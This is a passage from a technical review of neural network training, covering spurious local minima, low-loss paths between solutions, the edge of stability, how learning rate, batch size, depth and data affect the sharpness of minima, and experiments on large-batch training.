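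None of this shows how often training ends in a bad minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured it in a simple case. A target network with k ReLU neurons produced the answers, and a second network with n neurons learned to imitate it by gradient descent on random inputs. When n equals k, a perfect solution exists. They ran 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes and used a computer-assisted proof to confirm that the runs that got stuck were at true local minima. With six neurons in each network, 0.3% of runs got stuck. The share rose quickly with size, but adding one or two neurons to the learning network helped a great deal:

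| Neurons in the target network | Stuck with the same number | Stuck with one extra | Stuck with two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18.0% | none |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none |

The first column of results seems to contradict Choromanska and colleagues, who found fewer bad results in larger networks. But their task stayed the same as the network grew, whereas here the task grew too and left no spare neurons. How often bad results occur depends on how much larger the network is than it needs to be.

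The percentages also make the minima look worse than they are. With 20 neurons in each network, 94% of runs got stuck, at an average loss of 0.033. Always predicting the average answer would give a loss of about 3.4, so the stuck runs had removed about 99% of that loss. The theorems count any minimum above the lowest loss as bad, however small the difference. Similarly, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that these methods can fail to approach the lowest achievable loss in deep networks, but this does not by itself mean that they end far above it.

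Later work explains why the extra neurons help. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several families of these minima into saddles. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds that stuck runs cluster at a few distinct loss levels, one for each family of minima, and that adding two neurons largely removes them.

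Extra width can help even when bad minima remain. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that two-layer ReLU networks of every width have bad minima, and gives an example where SGD very probably reaches a bad minimum in a small network and a global minimum in a large one. But width does not always help. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) studies networks in which each neuron raises its input to a fixed power, and shows that at any width they can have bad minima that training reaches from a sizeable region of starting points.

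### Low-loss paths between solutions

It is doubtful that solutions lie in separate hollows. Every solution has a vast number of copies elsewhere in the landscape, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. However, in 2018 two groups, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues, found paths between independently trained networks along which the training loss stayed close to zero. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* concludes that calling such solutions local optima is a misnomer.

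*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connected pairs of networks trained to add numbers modulo 97 by paths along which the loss never rose above 0.0015 and accuracy never fell below 99.85%. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the search for such paths to generative models. The general claim that these paths exist still rests on a limited number of successful searches. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that one earlier method had worked only for solutions already close together, and that another did not reliably connect independently trained ones.

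The low-loss paths between solutions usually bend, so a rise in loss along the straight line between two solutions, as in Keskar and colleagues' plots, does not prove that they lie in separate valleys. Even if training loss stays low along a path, the networks on it may not do equally well on new data.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the most direct evidence that common networks have little trouble reaching a low training loss. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which destroys any relation between image and label, and trained with the same settings as before. These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation:

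| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, and the networks fitted images of pure noise too. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, while its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

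If bad local minima were a serious obstacle, these networks should have struggled to fit random labels, which have no pattern to learn. Their success does not extend to every network and training recipe, since the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues turned on weight decay. They also did not test very deep plain networks.

The final training loss does not show whether a network has learned something useful. On ImageNet with true labels, the larger Inception reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy without regularisation. With data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), its training accuracy fell to 92.18%, but its test accuracy rose to 77.84%.

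### Perfect fits that test badly

Networks trained on random labels were bound to fail on the test images, because their labels carried no information. It takes a different experiment to show that a network can fit the true labels perfectly and still do badly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, did this in two stages:

1. Make several copies of each training image, blank out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and give every copy a random label. Train the network on these until it has memorised them.
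2. Starting from those weights, train the same network on the original images with their true labels.

They repeated this with four network designs and four sets of images, and compared the results with ordinary training from random weights. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the average test accuracies over five runs were:

| Method in the second stage | Random start | Spoiled start |
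|---|---|---|
| SGD alone | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row, so the 29-point difference in the first row is not due to how well the networks fit the training data. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell by up to about 40 points.

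From the spoiled start, SGD alone moved a distance of 0.21 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. It seems to have changed the memorising network only as much as it needed to fit the true labels. With all three additions, SGD moved 12.4 times the size of the final weights. Part of that increase arises because weight decay shrinks the final weights, and Liu and colleagues divide the distance by their size.

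This experiment does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks generalise fairly well without regularisation, since SGD alone still reached 84.8% from an ordinary random start. Nobody trains from a spoiled start in practice, but the experiment shows that SGD alone is not enough to get a network out of a bad region, and that the start and the training recipe both affect which solution it reaches.

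Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast without spoiling anything. Their proof suggests leaving the hidden weights random and solving directly for the output weights. This method always reaches zero training error, but the resulting networks did much worse on test images than the same networks trained with SGD.

For networks that fit their training data, only the sharpness claim in step 2 remains, so the question is which of the many low-loss solutions training reaches. The size of the weights might help distinguish these solutions, but smaller weights don't always mean lower test error. In linear models that start from zero, SGD finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed handwritten digits for such a model, the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

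Liu and colleagues found that the solutions reached from a spoiled start had larger weights and were easier to fool with slightly altered images. They did not measure curvature, so their experiment doesn't show whether the solutions that did worse on test data were also sharper.

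## What decides how sharp the final minimum is

A network that can fit its training data has many low-loss solutions, some far sharper than others. The learning rate, batch size, depth and data all affect which one training reaches. The learning rate comes first because it limits how sharp the solution can be, and the effect of the other three depends on whether training reaches that limit.

### Why gradient descent cannot settle in a very sharp minimum

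The one-weight loss ½k(w − 1)² has a sharpness of k and a gradient of k(w − 1). One step of gradient descent therefore gives

new w − 1 = (1 − ηk) × (old w − 1)

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηk. The distance shrinks when this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires k to be less than 2/η. If k is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum and lands further away each time.

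Cohen and colleagues use a sharpness of 20 as their example. With a learning rate of 0.09, the sharpness limit is 22.2 and each step multiplies a weight's offset from the minimum by −0.8, so a weight that starts 0.1 away is 0.011 away after ten steps. With a learning rate of 0.11, the limit is 18.2 and the factor is −1.2, so the same weight is 0.62 away after ten steps and about 910 away after fifty.

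With many weights, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. If a second direction has a curvature of 1, its factor at a learning rate of 0.11 is 0.89, so the weights approach the minimum in that direction while they move away from it in the first. One direction that is too steep is enough to make training diverge, so the largest eigenvalue matters more than the average. Momentum raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction of the previous update that carries over. For the common choice of β = 0.9, this is 3.8/η.

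### The edge of stability

The limit rules out sharper minima but doesn't determine where below it training will end. Cohen and colleagues studied this with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step and so has no batch noise. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run but stayed below its limit of 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, just as in the one-weight example. The swings grew for about 200 steps, until the training loss spiked. The run would then have diverged on an exact quadratic. Instead, the loss came back down and kept falling unevenly,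 while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 once the sharpness had levelled off. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new limit, so the earlier learning rate had been limiting it. Recipes that cut the learning rate during training, such as the one He and colleagues used for residual networks, therefore allow the sharpness to rise.

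They found the same pattern in convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation, and in a small transformer trained on text. They also approximated training with infinitely small steps for a 19-layer VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps, and the limit was only 12.5. Changing only the learning rate can therefore take the same network through regions about 180 times sharper.

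In shallow or wide networks, or on easy data, sharpness may rise too little to reach the limit at ordinary learning rates. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, sharpness often drops at the end of training. For two classes, the curvature of this loss for one example is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the right class. This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network can therefore look flatter only because it has become more confident, without changing any of its answers. This makes sharpness measured at the end of a run depend partly on how long the run lasted.

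In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, Marion and Chizat (2024) credit Damian and colleagues (2023) with an explanation of why the run doesn't diverge. When the weights swing a distance x to either side along the sharpest direction, the average loss rises by about ½ × sharpness × x². Gradient descent reduces this extra loss by moving to where the sharpness is lower. Bigger swings produce a stronger push, and the swings die down once the sharpness is low enough. This explains what stops the rise in sharpness but not why sharpness rises, which Cohen and colleagues list as an open question.

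### How instability can lead to flatter ground

Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, think these bursts of instability are useful. They use a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab)². Every point where a = 0 is a minimum, with a sharpness of 2b². Training starts at a = −0.1 and b = 10, where the sharpness is about 200 and the largest stable learning rate is 0.01. Each step with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − 2ηb² and b by 1 − 2ηa².

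With a learning rate of 0.0095, a shrinks to almost nothing within a few dozen steps and b hardly moves, so the run ends with a sharpness of about 200. With a learning rate of 0.011, the first step multiplies a by −1.2, and a keeps growing in magnitude, which makes b shrink. After 14 steps b has fallen to about 9.5, the factor multiplying a at each step is back between −1 and 1, and a begins to shrink. The run ends with b close to 8.96 and a sharpness of about 161, below the limit of 182 for that learning rate. The slightly larger learning rate led to a flatter minimum because the run was unstable at first.

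Wang and Roberts also emphasise an effect they call the rotational polarity of eigenvectors. The sharpest direction turns away from the more sensitive weight above the limit and towards it below the limit. They saw the same effect in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small pictures of clothing. The sharpest directions rotated smoothly as each instability grew, and the rotation reversed when they cut the learning rate. They propose that the rotations let training explore until it reaches a flatter region, but this is a conjecture. They point out that rotation alone does not guarantee a return to stability, and the recoveries in the real network were much more sudden than in the two-weight model.

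They then measured accuracy by training a 10-layer VGG network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent, at learning rates from far below the limit to the point where training diverged. Test accuracy barely changed below the limit, improved sharply above it, and fell again at extreme values. A 19-layer VGG network trained on all 50,000 images scored 67.09% with a learning rate of 0.1 and 73.56% with a learning rate of 3.2. For a 20-layer residual network with augmented data, accuracy rose from 83.66% to 87.32% over the same range.

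These runs had no batch noise, so a high learning rate must be able to improve test accuracy in some other way. Flatter minima are one possible explanation, but Wang and Roberts are cautious about it. When they held the learning rate fixed and varied the starting weights, sharpness did not always distinguish the better networks from the worse ones.

A later version, *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (Wang and Roberts, 2025), extends the work to SGD and reports that the flattening from instabilities persists there and outweighs the effect of batch noise. It appeared in *Neural Networks* in 2026. The University of Oxford's announcement, *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, makes rather broader claims than the mathematics supports, since the mathematics covers simplified models built from products of weights.

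### Batch size and the noise scale

Small batches add noise to every update. If C is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, the gradient averaged over a batch of B examples has a variance of C/B, and one update adds noise with a variance of η²C/B to the weights. Covering a given stretch of the path downhill takes a number of updates proportional to 1/η. The noise that accumulates over that stretch is therefore proportional to

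(1/η) × η²C/B = C × η/B

*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) argues that the learning rate and batch size affect the sharpness of the final minimum mainly through their ratio, η/B. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 50 has the same ratio as a learning rate of 0.5 with batches of 250. Each update in the second case adds five times as much noise variance, but an epoch has only a fifth as many updates, so the total per epoch is the same. Smith and Le independently derived a similar "noise scale" in the same year and found that test accuracy is best at an intermediate value of it.

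A formula borrowed from physics puts numbers on the idea that noise shakes the weights out of narrow valleys. Suppose the noise is equally strong in every direction and training runs long enough to forget where it started. For two minima A and B, the odds of finding the weights near one or the other are then

chance of A / chance of B = √(det H_B / det H_A) × exp((loss at B − loss at A) / 2T)

where det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues and T, the equivalent of temperature, is proportional to η/B. Take a model with one weight, and let A have a curvature of 1 and B a curvature of 100. If the two are equally deep, A is ten times as likely. If the loss at B is lower by 0.01, A is still about six times as likely when T = 0.01, but when T = 0.001 the odds are about 15 to 1 in favour of B. More noise makes width count for more and depth for less. Jastrzębski and colleagues say themselves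 that these assumptions are too restrictive to carry over directly to real networks.

In their experiments, an 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 followed nearly the same learning curve with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 as with 0.005 and 640, which have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size. When they plotted the loss along the line between two solutions trained at the same ratio, the two minima looked equally wide. When the ratios differed, the minimum from the lower ratio looked sharper. They also trained many four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000. As the ratio rose, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell and accuracy on held-out images rose.

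Varying the noise during training, through either the learning rate or the batch size, gave the VGG network a flatter minimum and higher test accuracy. With both held constant, its final sharpness was 19.46 and its test accuracy was 88.17%. Alternating the learning rate between a high and a low value gave 10.96 and 90.23%, and alternating the batch size instead gave 9.04 and 90.24%.

The rule fails if the learning rate and batch size both grow by a large enough factor. The learning curves then stop matching, and this happens at a smaller factor when the training set is smaller. One reason is that the derivation assumes small steps. The 2/η limit also depends only on the learning rate, so two runs with the same ratio can have very different limits. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) found numerically that the three-factor relationship may fail outside the special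 case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered, and that a version with the Hessian as a separate fourth factor did better.

Cohen and colleagues also ran SGD at several batch sizes with a fixed learning rate. With large batches, sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, as in full-batch training. It stayed lower with smaller batches, and with batches of 8 and cross-entropy loss it fell for most of the run. This suggests that sharpness climbs during training until something stops it, and that batch noise stops it earlier, whereas Keskar and colleagues explained their sharp minima by saying that large-batch runs lack the noise to escape from the nearest sharp valley. No simple formula yet predicts the level at which sharpness settles with small batches, as 2/η does for full-batch training.

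### When SGD ends at sharp solutions

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that batch noise has no built-in preference for flat minima. They start from earlier theoretical work, which found that SGD with a small learning rate behaves like exact descent on

training loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

At a solution, the gradient averaged over all the data is zero, but the gradients of individual batches can be nonzero. SGD therefore drifts, among solutions with equal training loss, to those with the smallest batch gradients. Xu and colleagues call this minimal fluctuation.

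Small fluctuation and low sharpness often go together, but not always. Suppose a network has two outputs, and the labels for each contain some noise that the network cannot fit. Let s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly each output reacts to changes in the weights, and let n₁ and n₂ be the variances of the label noise. Near the best fit, with squared-error loss,

sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues ≈ s₁ + s₂

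average squared gradient ≈ n₁s₁ + n₂s₂

If n₁ and n₂ are equal, the flattest solution also has the smallest gradients. Suppose instead that n₁ = 100 and n₂ = 1, and compare two made-up solutions. The first has s₁ = s₂ = 5, so its eigenvalues add up to 10 and its average squared gradient is 505. The second has s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 50, so its eigenvalues add up to 51 and its average squared gradient is 150. SGD drifts to the second, which is about five times as sharp, because an output whose labels have little noise can react strongly without adding much to the average squared gradient.

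Xu and colleagues solved this problem exactly for deep linear networks. These networks have infinitely many solutions, some of them arbitrarily sharp, but the theory predicts the same final sharpness whatever the starting weights. When the noise is the same in every output, that sharpness is the lowest possible. In a special case with two outputs, one with σ times as much noise as the other, the largest eigenvalue for a very deep network is about σ times its lowest possible value. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpness stopped rising, so batch noise was causing the rise.

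They also trained fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, which also ended at sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven. They suggest this may help explain why transformers sharpen when learning to predict text, since a word like "the" is much easier to predict than a noun or a verb.

The theory holds for small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues say that it cannot explain the edge of stability. It also requires label noise that the network cannot fit. If a network fits every example perfectly, every batch gradient is zero, so the extra term is the same for all such solutions. The networks in Keskar and colleagues' experiments got almost every training example right, which is close to that case. So the theory is a better guide to language models than to the image classifiers behind step 3.

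Most evidence on image classifiers still suggests that smaller batches lead to flatter solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, concludes that SGD solutions tend to be flatter than full-batch ones at the same learning rate, but notes that uneven label noise can reverse the effect.

### Depth in a product of weights

Step 1 of the argument concerns depth, whose effect on sharpness is easiest to see in the chain of one-weight layers from the earlier discussion of linear networks. If the chain has L layers with weights x₁ to x_L, and has to output a positive number y when the input is 1, the loss is

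½(x₁x₂…x_L − y)²

The loss is zero wherever the weights multiply to y. At such a point, increasing weight xᵢ by a small amount changes the output by y/xᵢ times that amount. The Hessian there has only one eigenvalue that is not zero, and it is the sum of the squares of these rates:

sharpness = y² × (1/x₁² + 1/x₂² + … + 1/x_L²)

This has no upper limit. For y = 1 and two layers, the weights 1 and 1 give a sharpness of 2, while 100 and 0.01 give about 10,000. It does have a lower limit. The average of several positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, and the geometric mean of the terms 1/xᵢ² is y^(−2/L), because the weights multiply to y. Hence

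least possible sharpness = L × y^(2 − 2/L)

which the chain reaches when all its weights have the same size, y^(1/L).

| Layers | y = 0.1 | y = 1 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 10 | 631 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 100 | 9,550 |

For y = 1 the least sharpness equals the number of layers. For y = 10 it rises much faster with depth, and for y = 0.1 it first falls and then slowly rises. Depth makes the flattest available minimum sharper in most of these cases, as the argument about depth predicts. But every chain in a column computes the same function, multiplying its input by y, so test error is the same at every depth even where sharpness increases a hundredfold.

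Gradient descent cannot settle at any solution if even the flattest one has sharpness above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For y = 1, the learning rate must therefore be below 1 with two layers and below 0.02 with a hundred.

The starting weights also affect which solution training reaches. With very small steps, the squares of all the weights change at the same rate, so the difference between any two squares stays constant. Weights that start small therefore stay nearly equal in size and end close to the flattest solution. If a two-layer chain starts at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 with y = 1, the difference between the squares remains 9, and the chain ends with a sharpness of about 9.2, compared with 2 at the flattest solution.

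### Depth in larger networks

Marion and Chizat proved a version of this result for linear networks with many inputs and one output. Their loss has no factor of ½, which doubles every sharpness. If w is the vector of weights that fits the data best, the least possible sharpness is at least

2 × L × |w|^(2 − 2/L) × a

where |w| is the length of w and a measures how much the inputs vary along its direction. They also prove an upper bound, which equals the lower one when the inputs vary by the same amount in every direction. In the main setting they study there are more examples than input values, so the best fit is unique. Every minimum then computes the same function and has the same test error, however sharp it is. Marion and Chizat accordingly present sharpness as a guide to training and leave its link with generalisation to later work.

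They also prove that training with very small steps ends at a solution whose sharpness is at most a constant times the minimum, provided that the weights start small or start as in a residual network. The constant does not grow with depth or width. In their experiments at ordinary learning rates, networks with small starting weights ended near the minimum sharpness. Larger starting weights led to sharper solutions, until the sharpness levelled off at 2/η. Training failed once the learning rate was too high for even the flattest solution, and this threshold fell with depth as the formula predicts.

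Nonlinear networks behave similarly. Cohen and colleagues trained tanh networks (tanh is a smooth alternative to the ReLU) with one to four hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using steps small enough that the 2/η limit did not restrict sharpness. Sharpness rose more in the deeper networks.

The limit can hide this effect at ordinary learning rates. If a shallow and a deep network reach the edge of stability with the same learning rate, the sharpness of both ends up near 2/η. Depth then changes the final sharpness mainly by requiring a different learning rate. Li and colleagues' 56-layer plain network trained well only at a learning rate of 0.01, while their 20-layer one used 0.1. For full-batch training without momentum, the sharpness limits at those rates are 200 and 20. If the deeper network ended at a sharper minimum, its lower learning rate may have been the immediate cause.

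### Difficult data

In the product-of-weights model, the answer y affects sharpness as much as the depth does. In *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) extend this idea to whole data sets, using a linear network with several inputs but only one neuron in each layer. They define the difficulty of a data set, Q, as the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits all its labels exactly.

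Suppose two training examples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and labels 1 and −1. The weights (0, 1) fit them, so Q = 1. If the inputs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the weights must be (0, 10) and Q = 100. The second data set is harder to fit because its two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels. For a single example with input 1 and label y, Q is y², so the least sharpness in the table above is L × Q^(1 − 1/L).

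For two layers, Yoo and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the sharpness of any solution. The bounds depend on Q and on the imbalance between the layers. Very small steps preserve this imbalance, but ordinary gradient descent and SGD slowly increase it. In this model, the increase shifts weight from the second layer to the first, which usually lowers both bounds. This is another possible reason why large learning rates and small batches lead to flatter solutions, and it doesn't require training to escape from one valley to another.

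The model reproduced the main patterns seen in real networks. When trained to tell cats from dogs in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it became sharper with more layers, with larger batches, and with lower learning rates when batches were small. Training on more images also made it sharper. Yoo and colleagues found that Q rose with the number of examples in two image datasets and one speech dataset, and that it could also predict the sharpening of larger, nonlinear networks. The effect of width remains unsettled. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks with cross-entropy loss, but Yoo and colleagues saw no clear trend with squared error.

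The effect of data size is hard to reconcile with step 3. Cohen and colleagues also found, in a tanh network with two hidden layers, that sharpness rose more when they trained on more CIFAR-10 images. More training data usually lowers test error, so among networks trained on different amounts of data, the one at the sharper minimum will probably often have the lower test error.

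## Does the large-batch gap remain when training is matched?

Changing the batch size also changes the number of updates per epoch, the noise in each update and, in networks with batch normalisation, the number of examples used to compute each mean and variance. Keskar and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for both batch sizes, so some of the accuracy lost with large batches may be due to settings that suited only small ones. If better settings restore that accuracy, the large-batch gap is weaker evidence that sharp minima generalise badly.

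### Three corrections to the recipe

Hoffer and colleagues tested this in *Train longer, generalize better*. They trained six image classifiers with small batches of 128 examples (256 for one of them) and with large batches of 4,096. Then they corrected the large-batch recipe in three steps:

1. Raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size.
2. Compute the batch normalisation statistics over small groups of 128 examples.
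3. Train until the large-batch run has made as many updates as the small-batch run.

The square root comes from the random part of each update, whose variance is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. When B grows 32-fold, from 128 to 4,096, this variance stays the same if η grows by √32, or about 5.7, so a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.57. The average step grows by the same factor, but it was so much smaller than the random part that this made little difference. Hoffer and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradient in the first few updates to stop the runs from diverging.

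The second correction, which Hoffer and colleagues call ghost batch normalisation, splits the batch of 4,096 into 32 groups of 128 and normalises each group separately. Batch normalisation makes a network's response to one image depend on the other images in the batch. This influence varies randomly between updates when the groups are small but hardly varies in a batch of 4,096, so splitting the batch restores the variation.

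A 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 92.83% test accuracy with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. The higher learning rate brought the large-batch result up to 89.30%, the small groups to 90.50%, and the extra updates to 93.07%, slightly above the small-batch figure. The other networks followed the same pattern:

| Network | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Plus small groups | Plus equal updates |
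|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| 44-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide 16-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

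On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected gap was 3.9 percentage points for the shallow network, 6.7 for the 44-layer one and 8.2 for VGG. The gap was larger for the deeper networks, but none of the three lost any accuracy when large-batch training used as many updates as small-batch training. The networks differ in more than depth, so this comparison only suggests that depth widens the uncorrected gap.

### A random walk over a rugged surface

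To explain why the number of updates matters, Hoffer and colleagues measured how far the weights of the 44-layer network moved from their starting point. At every batch size, the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. A random walk on a flat surface covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps take it ten times as far. With logarithmic growth, increasing the number of updates from 1,000 to 100,000 takes the weights only 1.7 times as far.

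Physicists had already studied a particle that behaves this way as it moves at random over a rugged surface, where differences in height tend to grow with distance. To get a distance d from its start, the particle must cross barriers with a height proportional to d, and the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. It therefore takes roughly e^d to travel a distance d, so the distance covered in time t is roughly log t. Hoffer and colleagues also moved the 44-layer network's initial weights by random amounts in 1,000 random directions, and the typical change in loss grew in proportion to the distance, as in the physical model.

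They then argue informally that the weights must travel at least a distance d to reach a minimum of width d, which takes about e^d updates, so a large-batch run with 1/32 of the updates stops before reaching the wide minima. They still assume that flat minima generalise better, and dispute only why large batches miss them.

Logarithmic growth alone is weak evidence for a rugged landscape. Soudry and colleagues later proved that the weights also grow logarithmically in logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, when a straight boundary can separate the classes. That problem's loss surface is convex, so it has no barriers to cross.

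### What counts as a match

Equal updates are expensive. With 50,000 training images, 200 epochs take about 78,000 updates with batches of 128 and 2,400 with batches of 4,096. Giving the larger batch 78,000 updates means training for 6,400 epochs and computing 32 times as many gradients. A comparison between batch sizes can therefore be fair in different senses:

- **Equal epochs:** both runs process the same number of examples, so the large batch gets fewer updates.
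- **Equal updates:** both runs change the weights equally often, so the large batch processes more examples.
- **Equal tuning:** each batch size gets its own search for a good learning rate and other settings, with the same number of trials.

Equal tuning can be combined with either of the other two. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, sorted earlier studies by these choices and concluded that the choices explain much of the disagreement over whether large batches do harm.

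### Equal epochs

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, made the best-known case for large batches at equal epochs. They trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet for 90 epochs with batches of either 256 or 8,192 images. The large-batch run used about 14,000 updates instead of 450,000 and took an hour on 256 processors.

They multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, from 0.1 to 3.2. If the gradient hardly changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long ends in nearly the same place. The assumption fails at the start of training, when the weights change quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, a procedure called warmup. The error on held-out images was:

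| Batch size | Learning rate | Warmup | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual | 23.74% |

The square-root rule did worse here than in Hoffer and colleagues' experiments because the large-batch run made 32 times fewer updates than the small-batch run, while theirs made the same number. With a learning rate only 5.7 times as high, the weights can move less than a fifth as far in total. The linear rule makes up this shortfall by keeping the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates constant. At equal updates there is no shortfall, and Hoffer and colleagues found that the linear rule worked less well than the square-root rule on CIFAR-10.

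Goyal and colleagues' failed runs did worse mainly because they fit the training data poorly. Without warmup, the final training error was about 2.1 points higher than with small batches, more than the 1.2-point rise in held-out error. Held-out error stayed near the baseline up to batches of 8,192 and rose to 24.79% at 16,384, where training error was higher as well. Beyond 65,536, training diverged. Using a training set five times larger did not much change the batch size at which error began to rise. At a batch size of 8,192, held-out error rose by 0.28 points for the 101-layer network and 0.14 for the 50-layer one, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion about depth.

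Further changes to the recipe allowed larger batches. In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) trained the same design for 90 epochs with batches of about 32,000 and reached 74.9% accuracy in 15 minutes. They started with a different optimiser, raised the learning rate slowly and changed how batch normalisation collects its statistics. Their accuracy was still 1.4 points below the 76.3% that Goyal and colleagues got with batches of 8,192.

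Masters and Luschi (2018), in *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, also compared batch sizes at equal epochs and reached the opposite conclusion. They tried a wide range of learning rates at each batch size on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation did best on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4 or 8, and a 50-layer one did best on ImageNet with batches of 16 to 64. Warmup helped the larger batches, but they still did worse than the smaller ones.

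Their explanation relies on how up to date the gradients are, not on the shape of the minimum. Suppose a network processes 32 examples. With batches of four, it makes eight updates and computes each gradient at the latest weights. With one batch of 32, it computes every gradient at the old weights, so most of the gradients are slightly out of date. Small batches therefore have an advantage at equal epochs even if all minima are equally good.

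Depth made large batches harder to use in these experiments. Without batch normalisation, the 32-layer residual network failed to train with any batch size from 16 to 2,048 at any of the learning rates tested. It trained only with batches of 2, 4 and 8, and its best accuracy was 76%. At the larger batch sizes the network failed to fit the training data, as deep plain networks do, so this result isn't evidence that large batches find solutions that fit well but test badly.

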